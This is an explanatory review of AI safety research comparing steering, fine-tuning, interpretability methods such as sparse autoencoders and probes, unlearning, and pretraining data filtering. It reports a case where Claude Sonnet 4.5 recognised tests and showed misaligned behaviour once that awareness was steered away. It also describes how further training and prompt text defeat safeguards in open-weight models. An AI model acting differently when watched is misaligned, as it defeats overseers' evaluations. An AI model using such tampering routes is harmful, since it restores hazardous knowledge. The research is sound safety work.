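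Prompting may be closely related to steering and fine-tuning, according to two theoretical papers from 2025 that Heyman and Vandeputte cite. *Learning without Training*, by Dherin, Munn and colleagues, indicates that the effects of prompts, steering vectors and forms of fine-tuning that need little compute can all be written as small updates to a model's weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, argues that prompts and constant steering vectors are two ways of changing how much probability a model assigns to a hidden concept. These accounts make it harder to argue that the methods are too different to compare, though neither implies that they work equally well in practice.

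Meral and colleagues tested the idea outside language models, on diffusion transformers, which produce an image or video by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Developers often improve these models with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights so that the output scores higher on some automatic measure, such as whether the words in a picture are legible or whether people would like the image. Such improvements seem to require a different change for each prompt, because the words or objects to be shown differ between prompts.

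The team took eight public models that other developers had improved in this way. For each, they froze the original model and looked for steering vectors that would make it behave like the improved one. The vectors varied with the layer and the stage of the process but were the same for every prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the image models, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA update they replaced.

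These vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the improvement on six image models. On two video models they recovered 89.8% and 111.9%, so on the second the steered model scored higher than the model it was imitating. Meral and colleagues explain that the fitting procedure never used the score, and that small differences from the target can raise it as well as lower it.

The usual way of finding a steering vector is to average the differences in activations between the original and the improved model. This recovered 21.5% of the improvement in legible text, compared with 94.4% for the fitted vectors, and 12.2% of the improvement in placing the right objects in an image, compared with 95.9%. Someone who had tried only averaging could have concluded that steering can't do what reinforcement learning does.

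Fitting the vectors required a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so this part of the work does more to explain the improvement than to replace the training. Meral and colleagues then did without that model by applying reinforcement learning directly to the vectors, starting from zero, with the original weights frozen. On the two tasks they tried, legible text and human preference, the vectors achieved 104.6% and 103.6% of the improvement from training the weights.

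A fixed vector can help with different prompts because the frozen network mixes it with its own representation of each prompt, so the result differs from one prompt to the next. When the team blocked the route by which the image-generating part of the network reads the steered text, most of the improvement disappeared. The same block removed most of the improvement in the fine-tuned models, which suggests that both kinds of training rely on the same mechanism.

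Image generation may be a favourable case, and most of the scores are ones that reinforcement learning was designed to raise. Meral and colleagues also cite some evidence from language models. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning.

In AxBench tests, several methods add one constant vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and differ only in how they find it. The difference of means scored 0.322, ReFT-r1 0.630, and a vector that Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate a prompt 0.903. LoRA, which changes the weights, scored 0.602. How researchers found the vector affected the score more than whether they changed activations or weights, so a paper that tests one steering method against one form of fine-tuning can't show which approach is better.

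## Interpretability for AI safety and the wider interpretability literature

Interpretability researchers had been arguing about missing comparisons for about two years by the time AxBench showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) performed far worse than prompting. The argument grew out of a broader complaint that people who studied the internals of language models for AI safety ignored others who had been doing similar work for longer. People on both sides described, attacked and defended this separation, whereas in unlearning or editing a reader mostly has to infer it from the baselines that papers leave out.

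### How "mechanistic" came to name a community

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, meaning the intermediate steps that turn an input into an output. A looser technical meaning covers any description of a model's internals. The other two meanings are cultural. One covers work from a particular community, whatever its methods, and the other covers all interpretability research.

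Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were analysing how neural networks handle grammar by 2016. They started a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and their main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), gave interpretability its own conference track in 2020. That same year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" for working out the algorithms inside image models. He wanted to distinguish this from most interpretability research on images, which highlighted the pixels that had influenced an output. The approach was new in computer vision. But the research moved to language models in 2021, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that its goals and methods there continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

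Many people who joined the AI safety interpretability community came from outside NLP, drawn by the argument that language models could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because it might help others build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know the community was growing.

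The resulting boundary could be odd. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Neel Nanda classed ROME as not mechanistic. Yet he counted activation patching, the technique ROME uses to find the layer to edit, as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace activation patching to two earlier papers from 2020.

The separation also affected the use of baselines. NLP researchers had learned to distrust probes as evidence of what information a model's activations contain. In experiments from 2018 and 2019, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's representations, which showed how misleading a probe could be without a proper control. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the same criticisms apply to newer methods, including SAEs. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a paper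 on controlling language models through their internal representations had ignored about five years of related work, including direct precedents and better baselines.

NLP researchers have since adopted the label. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about interpretability papers. It classed 27% of those at ACL's 2025 conference as mainly mechanistic, compared with an average of 19% at three general machine learning conferences. The two communities may have merged, or NLP researchers may now be using a fashionable word for what they did before, which is how Saphra and Wiegreffe had explained the word's spread.

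### Casper's charge and the replies

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, complained that a few closely connected groups did most of the safety community's interpretability work. He wrote that he had often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects instead of concentrating on the literature. Casper had co-written a survey of interpretability with 21 sections on different kinds of research, and work from the safety community made up a significant part of only four.

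Casper's most detailed example concerned neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called them "polysemantic" in 2020 and used "superposition" for the way a network might represent more concepts than it has neurons. Casper pointed out that researchers had studied the problem as "entanglement" since at least 2012, in enough papers for a survey. He also found both "polysemous" and "superposition" in a 2016 paper about representing words as numbers. In 2022 Anthropic researchers tried to make neurons easier to interpret by having those in the same layer compete with each other. Casper replied that AlexNet, an image network from 2012, had already used a form of this competition. He accepted that Olah and colleagues knew about the entanglement literature and that their later work discussed it more thoroughly, but he thought the new vocabulary had cut younger researchers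 off from useful older methods.

Another example was program synthesis, which means writing programs automatically, for instance from examples of their intended output. To explain a network mechanistically, a researcher guesses what algorithm it uses and then tests the guess. Casper compared the guessing to program synthesis, which computer scientists already knew to be very hard on large problems. He thought safety researchers could make these guesses by hand only because they had chosen simple tasks. Other researchers had built automatic tools, including some that extract decision trees from networks, and Casper thought some of this work had got further toward the safety community's goals than the community itself had.

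Several readers agreed, and one reported the same isolation in research on how AI systems could learn human values. Another thought Casper had overstated his case. This reader wrote that explaining networks might require program synthesis, but that this was far from obvious, and that suggesting researchers read another field's work does not show they have reinvented it. The reader also defended work on simple problems, saying it has often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper answered that such work should eventually produce tools that compete with the alternatives, and that after six years he had seen no clear trend in that direction.

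A different critic considered it normal for groups in a large field to work on one topic under different names. To show that this was harmful, the critic argued, Casper would need cases in which someone had presented an already published result as new, or in which the different terms had caused needless confusion. Missing citations were not enough, because two papers can share an idea without doing the same technical work. The critic also considered renaming and starting from scratch valuable parts of scholarship. Casper replied that the difference in terms had confused and limited him. He added that entanglement research had produced useful methods for building more interpretable models, while the safety community had not.

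One exchange about whether separate work can bring something new concerned finite factored sets, a theory of causality developed by alignment researchers. A reader took another person to be claiming that academic work had already covered the theory, and asked for evidence. That person replied that the two approaches were distinct but shared a motivating question, how to study causes when nobody has defined the variables in advance. The person thought the theory might still contribute new insights, but doubted that it would unless its developers knew the existing literature.

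The demand for specific duplicates was fair, and much of Casper's evidence consisted of resemblances. But different vocabularies make duplicates harder to find, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that few exist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, tries to separate disagreements over terms from disagreements over claims, so that readers can compare methods described in different language. It calls the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer largely untested. Testing methods on a shared task can help answer that question without settling who had an idea first.

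### Two arguments about missing baselines

On 5 May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on SAEs. After it appeared later that month, Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, judged that it had achieved three of the ten. For each outcome to which he had given probability $p$, he awarded the paper $1-p$ points if it happened and $-p$ if it did not. The total is therefore the number of achievements minus the sum of his probabilities:

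$$3 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = -0.74$$

His probabilities must have added up to 3.74, so the paper fell short of his expectations by less than one achievement. The outcomes that happened were exactly those he had thought more likely than not. His criticism depended more on which outcomes were missing than on how many. The paper had identified features related to safety, but Anthropic had not shown that SAEs could match other methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

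A reader asked whether the paper's examples of steering a model with features counted as a practical task. Casper objected that the researchers had found features first and then shown what those features could do. He wanted them to start with a fixed list of changes, such as the factual edits in the ROME paper, try to make them with SAEs, and compare the results with those of existing editing, fine-tuning and steering methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE takes a lot of computing to train before it can be used to make any changes.

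Other readers defended the paper as a test of whether interpretability methods work on large models. The methods might have failed at that scale, and independent researchers could not run this test themselves, though they could run many of the other missing experiments. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have tested scale first, but it does not explain why the paper compared its method so little with others. One reader found such a comparison only in a brief passage in the appendix.

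The second argument followed a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi, Neel Nanda and others that refusal in language models depends on a single direction in their activations. One critic saw no useful improvement over existing methods. The critic thought the main advantage of working on a practical problem was having well-tuned baselines, but the team had no results that allowed a clean comparison with them. A defender replied that the choice of topic still mattered, because the team had chosen from a small set of practically important behaviours and found something, whereas a researcher who looks for anything interpretable is bound to find it. The critic agreed that this made the result slightly better.

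A sceptic then doubted that anyone who had first optimised fine-tuning carefully would choose the new technique. Another participant asked for evidence that fine-tuning was better. One of the researchers conceded that the team had not really engaged with the question, but said that even a new technique slightly worse than fine-tuning would be a partial victory and a clear advance on earlier interpretability work. The researcher accepted that others could reasonably insist on a technique better than fine-tuning.

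This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to understand the model. A technique based on a claim about a model's internals can support that claim by working as predicted, even if fine-tuning works better. Jørgensen and Hansen use steering in much the same way, to check what a feature represents. But nobody in the exchange had made the comparison that "slightly worse than fine-tuning" implies. The first critic said a convincing comparison would need to show the new technique beating the best existing one under the same assumptions, and to test a version based on SAEs against the most similar technique without them.

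Most interpretability papers do claim to make some comparisons. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to analyse 617 papers from conferences held between 2023 and 2025. About 77% claimed a new method as their main contribution, and about 74% claimed to compare their work with existing interpretability methods. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers agreed with the team's own in 88% of a sample of only 25. The 74% also covers only comparisons with other interpretability methods, so a paper that compared a new SAE with older SAEs would count, whereas Casper was asking for comparisons with fine-tuning and editing.

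### Google DeepMind's comparison with simple probes

Nanda was also on the Google DeepMind team that published such a test in March 2025. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) explain that nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE's features against. They therefore looked for a task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability and that had well-implemented baselines.

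The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's request. A good detector should still work when the user disguises the request in a way the detector has not seen. They trained all the probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new disguises. Some prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

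The baseline was a linear probe, which used all the numbers in an activation $h$. The SAE probe used only a few features:

$$s_{\text{linear}}(h) = w^\top h + b \qquad\qquad s_{\text{SAE}}(h) = \sum_{j \in S} u_j\, z_j(h) + c$$

Here $z_j(h)$ is how strongly feature $j$ responds, and $S$ is a set of $k$ features chosen using the training data. Training sets the weights $w$ and $u_j$ and the constants $b$ and $c$. The team expected the SAE probe to do better on new kinds of prompts because, with so few features, it should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns, such as a style of punctuation common in the harmful examples.

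They found instead that the linear probe generalised better to new prompts than the SAE probes. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and about 0.999 on the new ones, where 1 is perfect. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes fitted it and did nearly as well as the linear probe on similar prompts, but noticeably worse on the new ones.

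The team had built these SAEs themselves and tried to give them a fair chance. Because the original training text contained no real chatbot conversations, they trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on each SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Using the reconstructions barely lowered performance on similar prompts, but on new ones it lowered performance by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the improved ones. The SAEs had apparently discarded information that mattered most when the prompts changed.

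SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting them. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, which helped the linear probe too, so the results may understate how useful the SAEs were. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in a parallel study of SAE probes, found that simple methods without SAEs could also expose misleading patterns in data.

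That study's results were also largely negative. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to perform better. If a baseline does as well as an SAE, the task was easier than it seemed, so success on it is weaker evidence that the SAE has found something real. It also becomes less likely that interpretability offers a practical advantage elsewhere.

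Smith and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into a single task. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with a few features. Or the SAEs may have missed some of the relevant concepts, which better training might fix. They had also become unsure whether an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data.

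The team wrote that the probing results alone would not have changed their plans, but they also considered other teams' negative results on probing, on unlearning and, in AxBench, on steering. They reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat baselines. Together, these tests from several neighbouring fields led the team to give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority and to suggest that their field had invested too much in them, though they kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

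### How the priorities changed

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes much of the team's SAE work in 2024 as a series of tactical errors. The researchers had measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations from a small number of features, a score they could improve without learning what SAEs were useful for. They now recommend trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering and probes, and designing new ones only when those fail.

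The DeepMind team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, like Turner and colleagues' "Love" and "Hate" vector two years earlier. SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team notes that fine-tuning or better data is often enough, but that realistic data is very hard to produce for this problem. They think SAEs are still good at revealing things nobody was looking for, but that a purpose-made dataset usually works better once researchers know what they want to study.

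Anthropic's interpretability team also changed direction, for partly different reasons. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Lindsey points to recent incidents that the team had to investigate, and to models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better.

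*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such translator. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and the team trains both to make the reconstruction accurate. Kantamneni had earlier co-written the study in which simple methods matched SAEs, and this time the team compared its method with baselines on a practical task. AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and those with access to the translations did better than the baselines. These agents could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

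Other researchers have revisited the problem that made SAEs seem necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. He attributes much of the confusion in one early image model to ordinary design faults and weak tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons in language models and what those neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

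If these findings hold up, researchers may be able to study individual neurons directly, as NLP researchers were already doing in 2017, without first training an SAE to separate the concepts. Cammarata presents his argument as a working hypothesis. A neuron that researchers can interpret is also not necessarily useful for detecting harmful requests. They could test whether it is by again using a linear probe as a baseline, which takes little compute.

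## Unlearning, circuit breaking and data filtering for hazardous knowledge

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, and nobody can recall the copies. A safeguard in such an open-weight model therefore has to keep working even when others modify the model. Researchers call this property tamper resistance and measure it by how much further training is needed to make the safeguard fail.

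Researchers in different fields have proposed unlearning, circuit breaking and data filtering as ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models. Unlearning and circuit breaking change a model after it has been trained, while filtering changes the data used in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

### How each safeguard works

The unlearning method that appears most often in these comparisons is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), Li, Pan and colleagues' method for scrambling a model's activations on hazardous text. Based on the description in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the training loss is roughly

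$$\|h_\theta(x_F) - c\,u\|^2 + \lambda\,\|h_\theta(x_R) - h_{\theta_0}(x_R)\|^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $x_F$ is text from the forget set and $x_R$ is text from the retain set. The direction $u$ is random, and $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go. The first term pulls the activations for hazardous text towards one fixed, arbitrary point. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the activations for other text close to those of the original model, $\theta_0$.

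Circuit breaking comes from research on making models robust to adversarial prompts. It also scrambles activations, but without a fixed target. It trains small additions to the weights so that harmful text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. If the original activation were $(3, 4)$, then $(-4, 3)$ and $(8, -6)$ would both qualify, because their dot products with it are zero. The training also preserves the activations for harmless text.

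Latent adversarial training can be added to circuit breaking. It perturbs the model's activations during training to bring out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model not to show that behaviour even when perturbed.

Filtering removes text about the dangerous subject before pretraining. Document filtering discards a whole article if a keyword list or classifier flags it. Token filtering hides only the relevant words, so an article on hydroponic farming could lose a passage about foodborne illness and keep the rest. Strict unlearning requires a reference model retrained without the data to be forgotten. WMDP lacks one, but a model trained on filtered documents comes close.

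### Deep Ignorance: filtering against circuit breaking

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared data filtering with circuit breaking. A year earlier, Casper had complained that interpretability researchers did not test their methods against those of other fields. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack the knowledge covered by WMDP's biology questions.

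Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two blocklisted terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept some, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

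O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions scored 46%, far above chance. They therefore used 868 questions whose answers other models could not guess from the options alone, and a second test that scored each possible answer separately.

Before any further training, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the second test, where the filtered models scored no better than chance. A developer who saw only these results would have little reason to pay for a new pretraining run.

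The methods differed in how well they withstood further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject. By the end they had learned some of it but still performed well below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. In earlier research, safeguards added after pretraining had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

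Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. Many organisations fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could accidentally remove the circuit breaking.

Neither safeguard had much effect on general ability, which O'Brien and colleagues measured with questions on 53 subjects outside biology and tests of common sense and reading comprehension. But the models were small by current standards and lacked the training that turns a model into a chatbot. All the evidence on dangerous knowledge came from question-and-answer tests. The blocklist terms came from a collection of papers released with WMDP, so the filter may have suited this benchmark better than it would suit a developer's real concerns.

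Filtering alone failed when the prompt contained the missing knowledge. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models could use the abstract to answer, much as the unfiltered one did. Circuit breaking made it much harder for models to use the abstract, and models with both safeguards also resisted some other attacks better than models with only one. No combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and relevant text in the prompt.

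Filtering may also work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxicity and found no consistent gain in tamper resistance. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, which a filter can find, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with harm almost anywhere.

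### The thirteenfold gap between RMU and token removal

Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering with RMU in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small contain too little knowledge about weapons to test, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

They first used SAE features to label individual tokens as medical in a sample of text. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter the whole collection. They chose not to use SAEs throughout, partly because AxBench and related work found that simple probes classify text better.

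Rathi and Radford tested two kinds of token filtering. Masking lets the model read the medical words but not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces those words with a placeholder. On medical text, the largest model trained with token removal matched only an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token removal slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

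They defined tamper resistance as the amount of further training on medical papers needed to reach the unfiltered model's performance:

$$N(\theta) = \min\{\,n : \ell_n(\theta) \le \ell(\theta_{\text{unfiltered}})\,\}$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss on held-out medical text and $\ell_n(\theta)$ is that loss after training on $n$ more tokens. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model reached this point with 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained with token removal. It needed three times fewer than masking and 1.5 times fewer than document filtering. As a share of pretraining compute, the amount needed fell with model size for every safeguard, but fastest for RMU, so the gap widened.

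Before the further training, RMU looked stronger than filtering because its model was much worse at predicting medical text. Once that training began, the RMU model's loss dropped almost immediately, while the filtered models' losses fell gradually. This fits the earlier evidence that unlearning often suppresses knowledge without removing it from the weights.

However, the figure of 13 is a poor summary of how filtering compares with unlearning, because most of the gap is between two kinds of filtering. Token removal took nearly nine times as much further training to undo as document filtering (13 divided by 1.5). Document filtering took only 1.5 times as much as RMU, a far smaller gap than the tenfold difference that O'Brien and colleagues found between document filtering and circuit breaking.

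Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated part of the test in November with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, again with medicine as the subject. They applied RMU to a model trained on filtered documents, whereas Rathi and Radford had used it instead of filtering. They also interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on medical documents that the filter had removed. The table shows how much additional training each safeguard withstood, relative to document filtering (set to 1). The first column of results is calculated from Rathi and Radford's rounded ratios.

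| Safeguard | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 |
| RMU | about 0.7 | 1.5, on top of document filtering |
| Token masking | about 2 | not tested |
| Token removal | about 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining | not tested | 20.4 |

Token removal's lead over RMU fell from 13 times to about 1.5 times. The different use of RMU explains part of the drop, and model size may explain some of the rest. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, with 113 million parameters, RMU on top of filtering was slightly ahead of token removal. As the models grew, the ratio between RMU and document filtering hardly changed, while token removal improved, although the team also filtered more tokens in the largest model.

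The result for gradient ascent is more surprising, because on TOFU and MUSE the method often destroyed a model's usefulness. When applied during pretraining, it barely affected performance on general text and harmed biology performance less than RMU or token removal did. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that ordinary training keeps reinforcing useful predictions while the ascent steps weaken the medical ones. The stage at which a developer applies a method may therefore matter as much as the field it came from.

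All these safeguards failed quickly in absolute terms. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering failed after about 100,000 tokens and gradient ascent during pretraining after 2.09 million, or 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two tests had different criteria for failure. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style, without knowing enough to answer questions. On medical questions, the model with gradient ascent scored lower than the one with document filtering alone until the end of the test. By then it was no better protected than the model with token removal.

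### Whether one unlearning method can represent the field

O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking but not RMU, and Rathi and Radford did the reverse. Both teams justified their choice with versions of the same earlier benchmark, by Che, Casper and colleagues, in which both methods had scored well. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, because it was resource-intensive and delicate and had done badly in earlier tests. Glarou and Jaggi chose RMU because it was the most common baseline in such studies, which makes it convenient but doesn't show that it is the strongest.

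One method may be enough to support the broad conclusion. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Some delayed the return of WMDP's biology knowledge under certain conditions, but none prevented it.

The size of the gap depends much more on which unlearning method is compared. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared NPO with a hardened version on Zephyr-7B. After further training on 60 examples, the NPO model scored 63% on WMDP's biology questions, close to the 65.5% that Li, Pan and colleagues had measured before any unlearning, while the hardened version scored 36%. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reported that its method was 30 times more robust than its baselines on WMDP's computer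 security questions, where circuit breaking was among the methods tested.

The factor of 30 can't be compared directly with Rathi and Radford's factor of 13, because the experiments used different models, subjects and measures. But CIR appeared about four months before their study, and including it might have shown a much smaller gap. Their result applies to one configuration of RMU and supports only a weaker claim about unlearning in general.

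Even two unlearning methods are hard to compare if one has suppressed more knowledge than the other at the start. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore saved versions of each model during unlearning and compared those with nearly equal accuracy on the forget set. Its own method still had an advantage. The filtering studies did not match their models this way, and a developer can't easily adjust a filter to produce a chosen score because each attempt requires another pretraining run.

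### Repairing a finished model or training a new one

The cost of pretraining makes the comparison between these methods uneven. A developer can apply RMU or circuit breaking to an existing model with a short period of fine-tuning, but has to choose filtering before pretraining. The filter itself takes little compute, but adding one later means repeating the full training run.

Siddiqui and colleagues point out that filtering must find nearly all the documents that teach an unwanted capability, and that a developer who misses too many has to retrain the model. Learning-based methods, by contrast, can often work from an incomplete set of examples. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold helped, but it also somewhat reduced the model's other knowledge.

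Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may reconstruct unlearned dangerous knowledge by combining harmless facts it still has. Better tuning of the unlearning method may not fix this. Siddiqui and colleagues raise the same problem for filtering, so it isn't a reason to prefer either approach. The problem may grow as models get better at reasoning, and tests on small models can't detect that.

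A developer with a finished model can no longer filter its training data, so circuit breaking may still be better than nothing, even though filtering lasts longer. The comparison is more useful to a developer planning a new model, who could also use both safeguards, since circuit breaking covered a weakness of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

Filtering also changes how well safety fine-tuning works. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A ranking by tamper resistance alone would not show this difference.

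### What the delay may have cost

The WMDP paper came out in March 2024, and *Deep Ignorance* followed 17 months later. Anyone who pretrained an open model in between had no public comparison at that scale to help them decide whether to filter the training data. If they relied on unlearning scores measured before further training, they probably overestimated how long the protection would last. They cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded. Nobody can say how many developers would have chosen differently, since some were already filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had published precise details of what they removed or how they measured the effect.

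Developers of biological models had even less evidence to guide them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering that field's preferred safeguard. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect organisms such as animals and plants out of its training data, and those of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. As of October 2026, no one had tested how much further training such filtering could withstand in these models.

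Developers may also now trust filtering too much. In a LessWrong post from autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open models and that *Deep Ignorance* may have described it too favourably. He now thinks the paper should have emphasised more how attackers could get around it. He also worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, although he thought open-weight developers had barely begun to invest even in this limited measure. One reader asked which companies he meant, having seen little about filtering from open-model developers.

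In the same discussion, O'Brien mentioned the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which announced in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cited Reuters, Moonshot had removed cybersecurity-related data from its training text and reinforcement learning environments. The model scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, but it still did better than Moonshot's previous model.

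O'Brien thought these results looked weak, and they are far from the chance-level scores in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. If K3 was trained on unfiltered text, the new model started with much of the hazardous knowledge already in its weights, and filtering the later training data could not give it the protection that O'Brien and colleagues had measured.

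## Several methods applied to one model

Developers usually change a model more than once. Before releasing an open model, a company might correct some outdated facts, remove hazardous knowledge and then compress the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Papers on these methods mostly test each one on an otherwise unmodified model, so the company can't tell from their scores whether its corrections will survive compression or whether the hazardous knowledge will return.

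### Ten methods, tested in pairs

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of ten methods, mainly on Llama-3 8B. Three were editing methods, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, and each was used to install 50 ZsRE facts at a time. Another three, gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU, were unlearning methods meant to lower accuracy on WMDP's biology and computer security questions towards chance (25%). The other four were compression methods. Wanda and SparseGPT prune a model by setting a share of its weights to zero, while AWQ and GPTQ quantize it by storing each weight with fewer bits, such as four instead of 16.

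The team applied the methods in both orders. If $\kappa_{AB}$ is the score after method A and then method B, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better, the two measures are

$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(\kappa_{AB}, \kappa_{BA}) \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |\kappa_{AB} - \kappa_{BA}|$$

In one example, edits made with LoRA scored 0.58 when GPTQ compression came afterwards and 0.21 when compression came first. The order-free error, the loss that remains even in the better order, is 0.42 (1 − 0.58). The order sensitivity, the further loss from choosing the worse order, is 0.37 (0.58 − 0.21). The paper prints the formula for order-free error with a minimum, but its results use the maximum.

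The table shows edit success for every editor and compression method, with 25% pruning or four-bit quantization. In each pair, the first number is for editing before compressing and the second is for compressing before editing. Some numbers are calculated from the paper's rounded error scores.

| Compression | Fine-tuning | LoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Wanda | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.95 |
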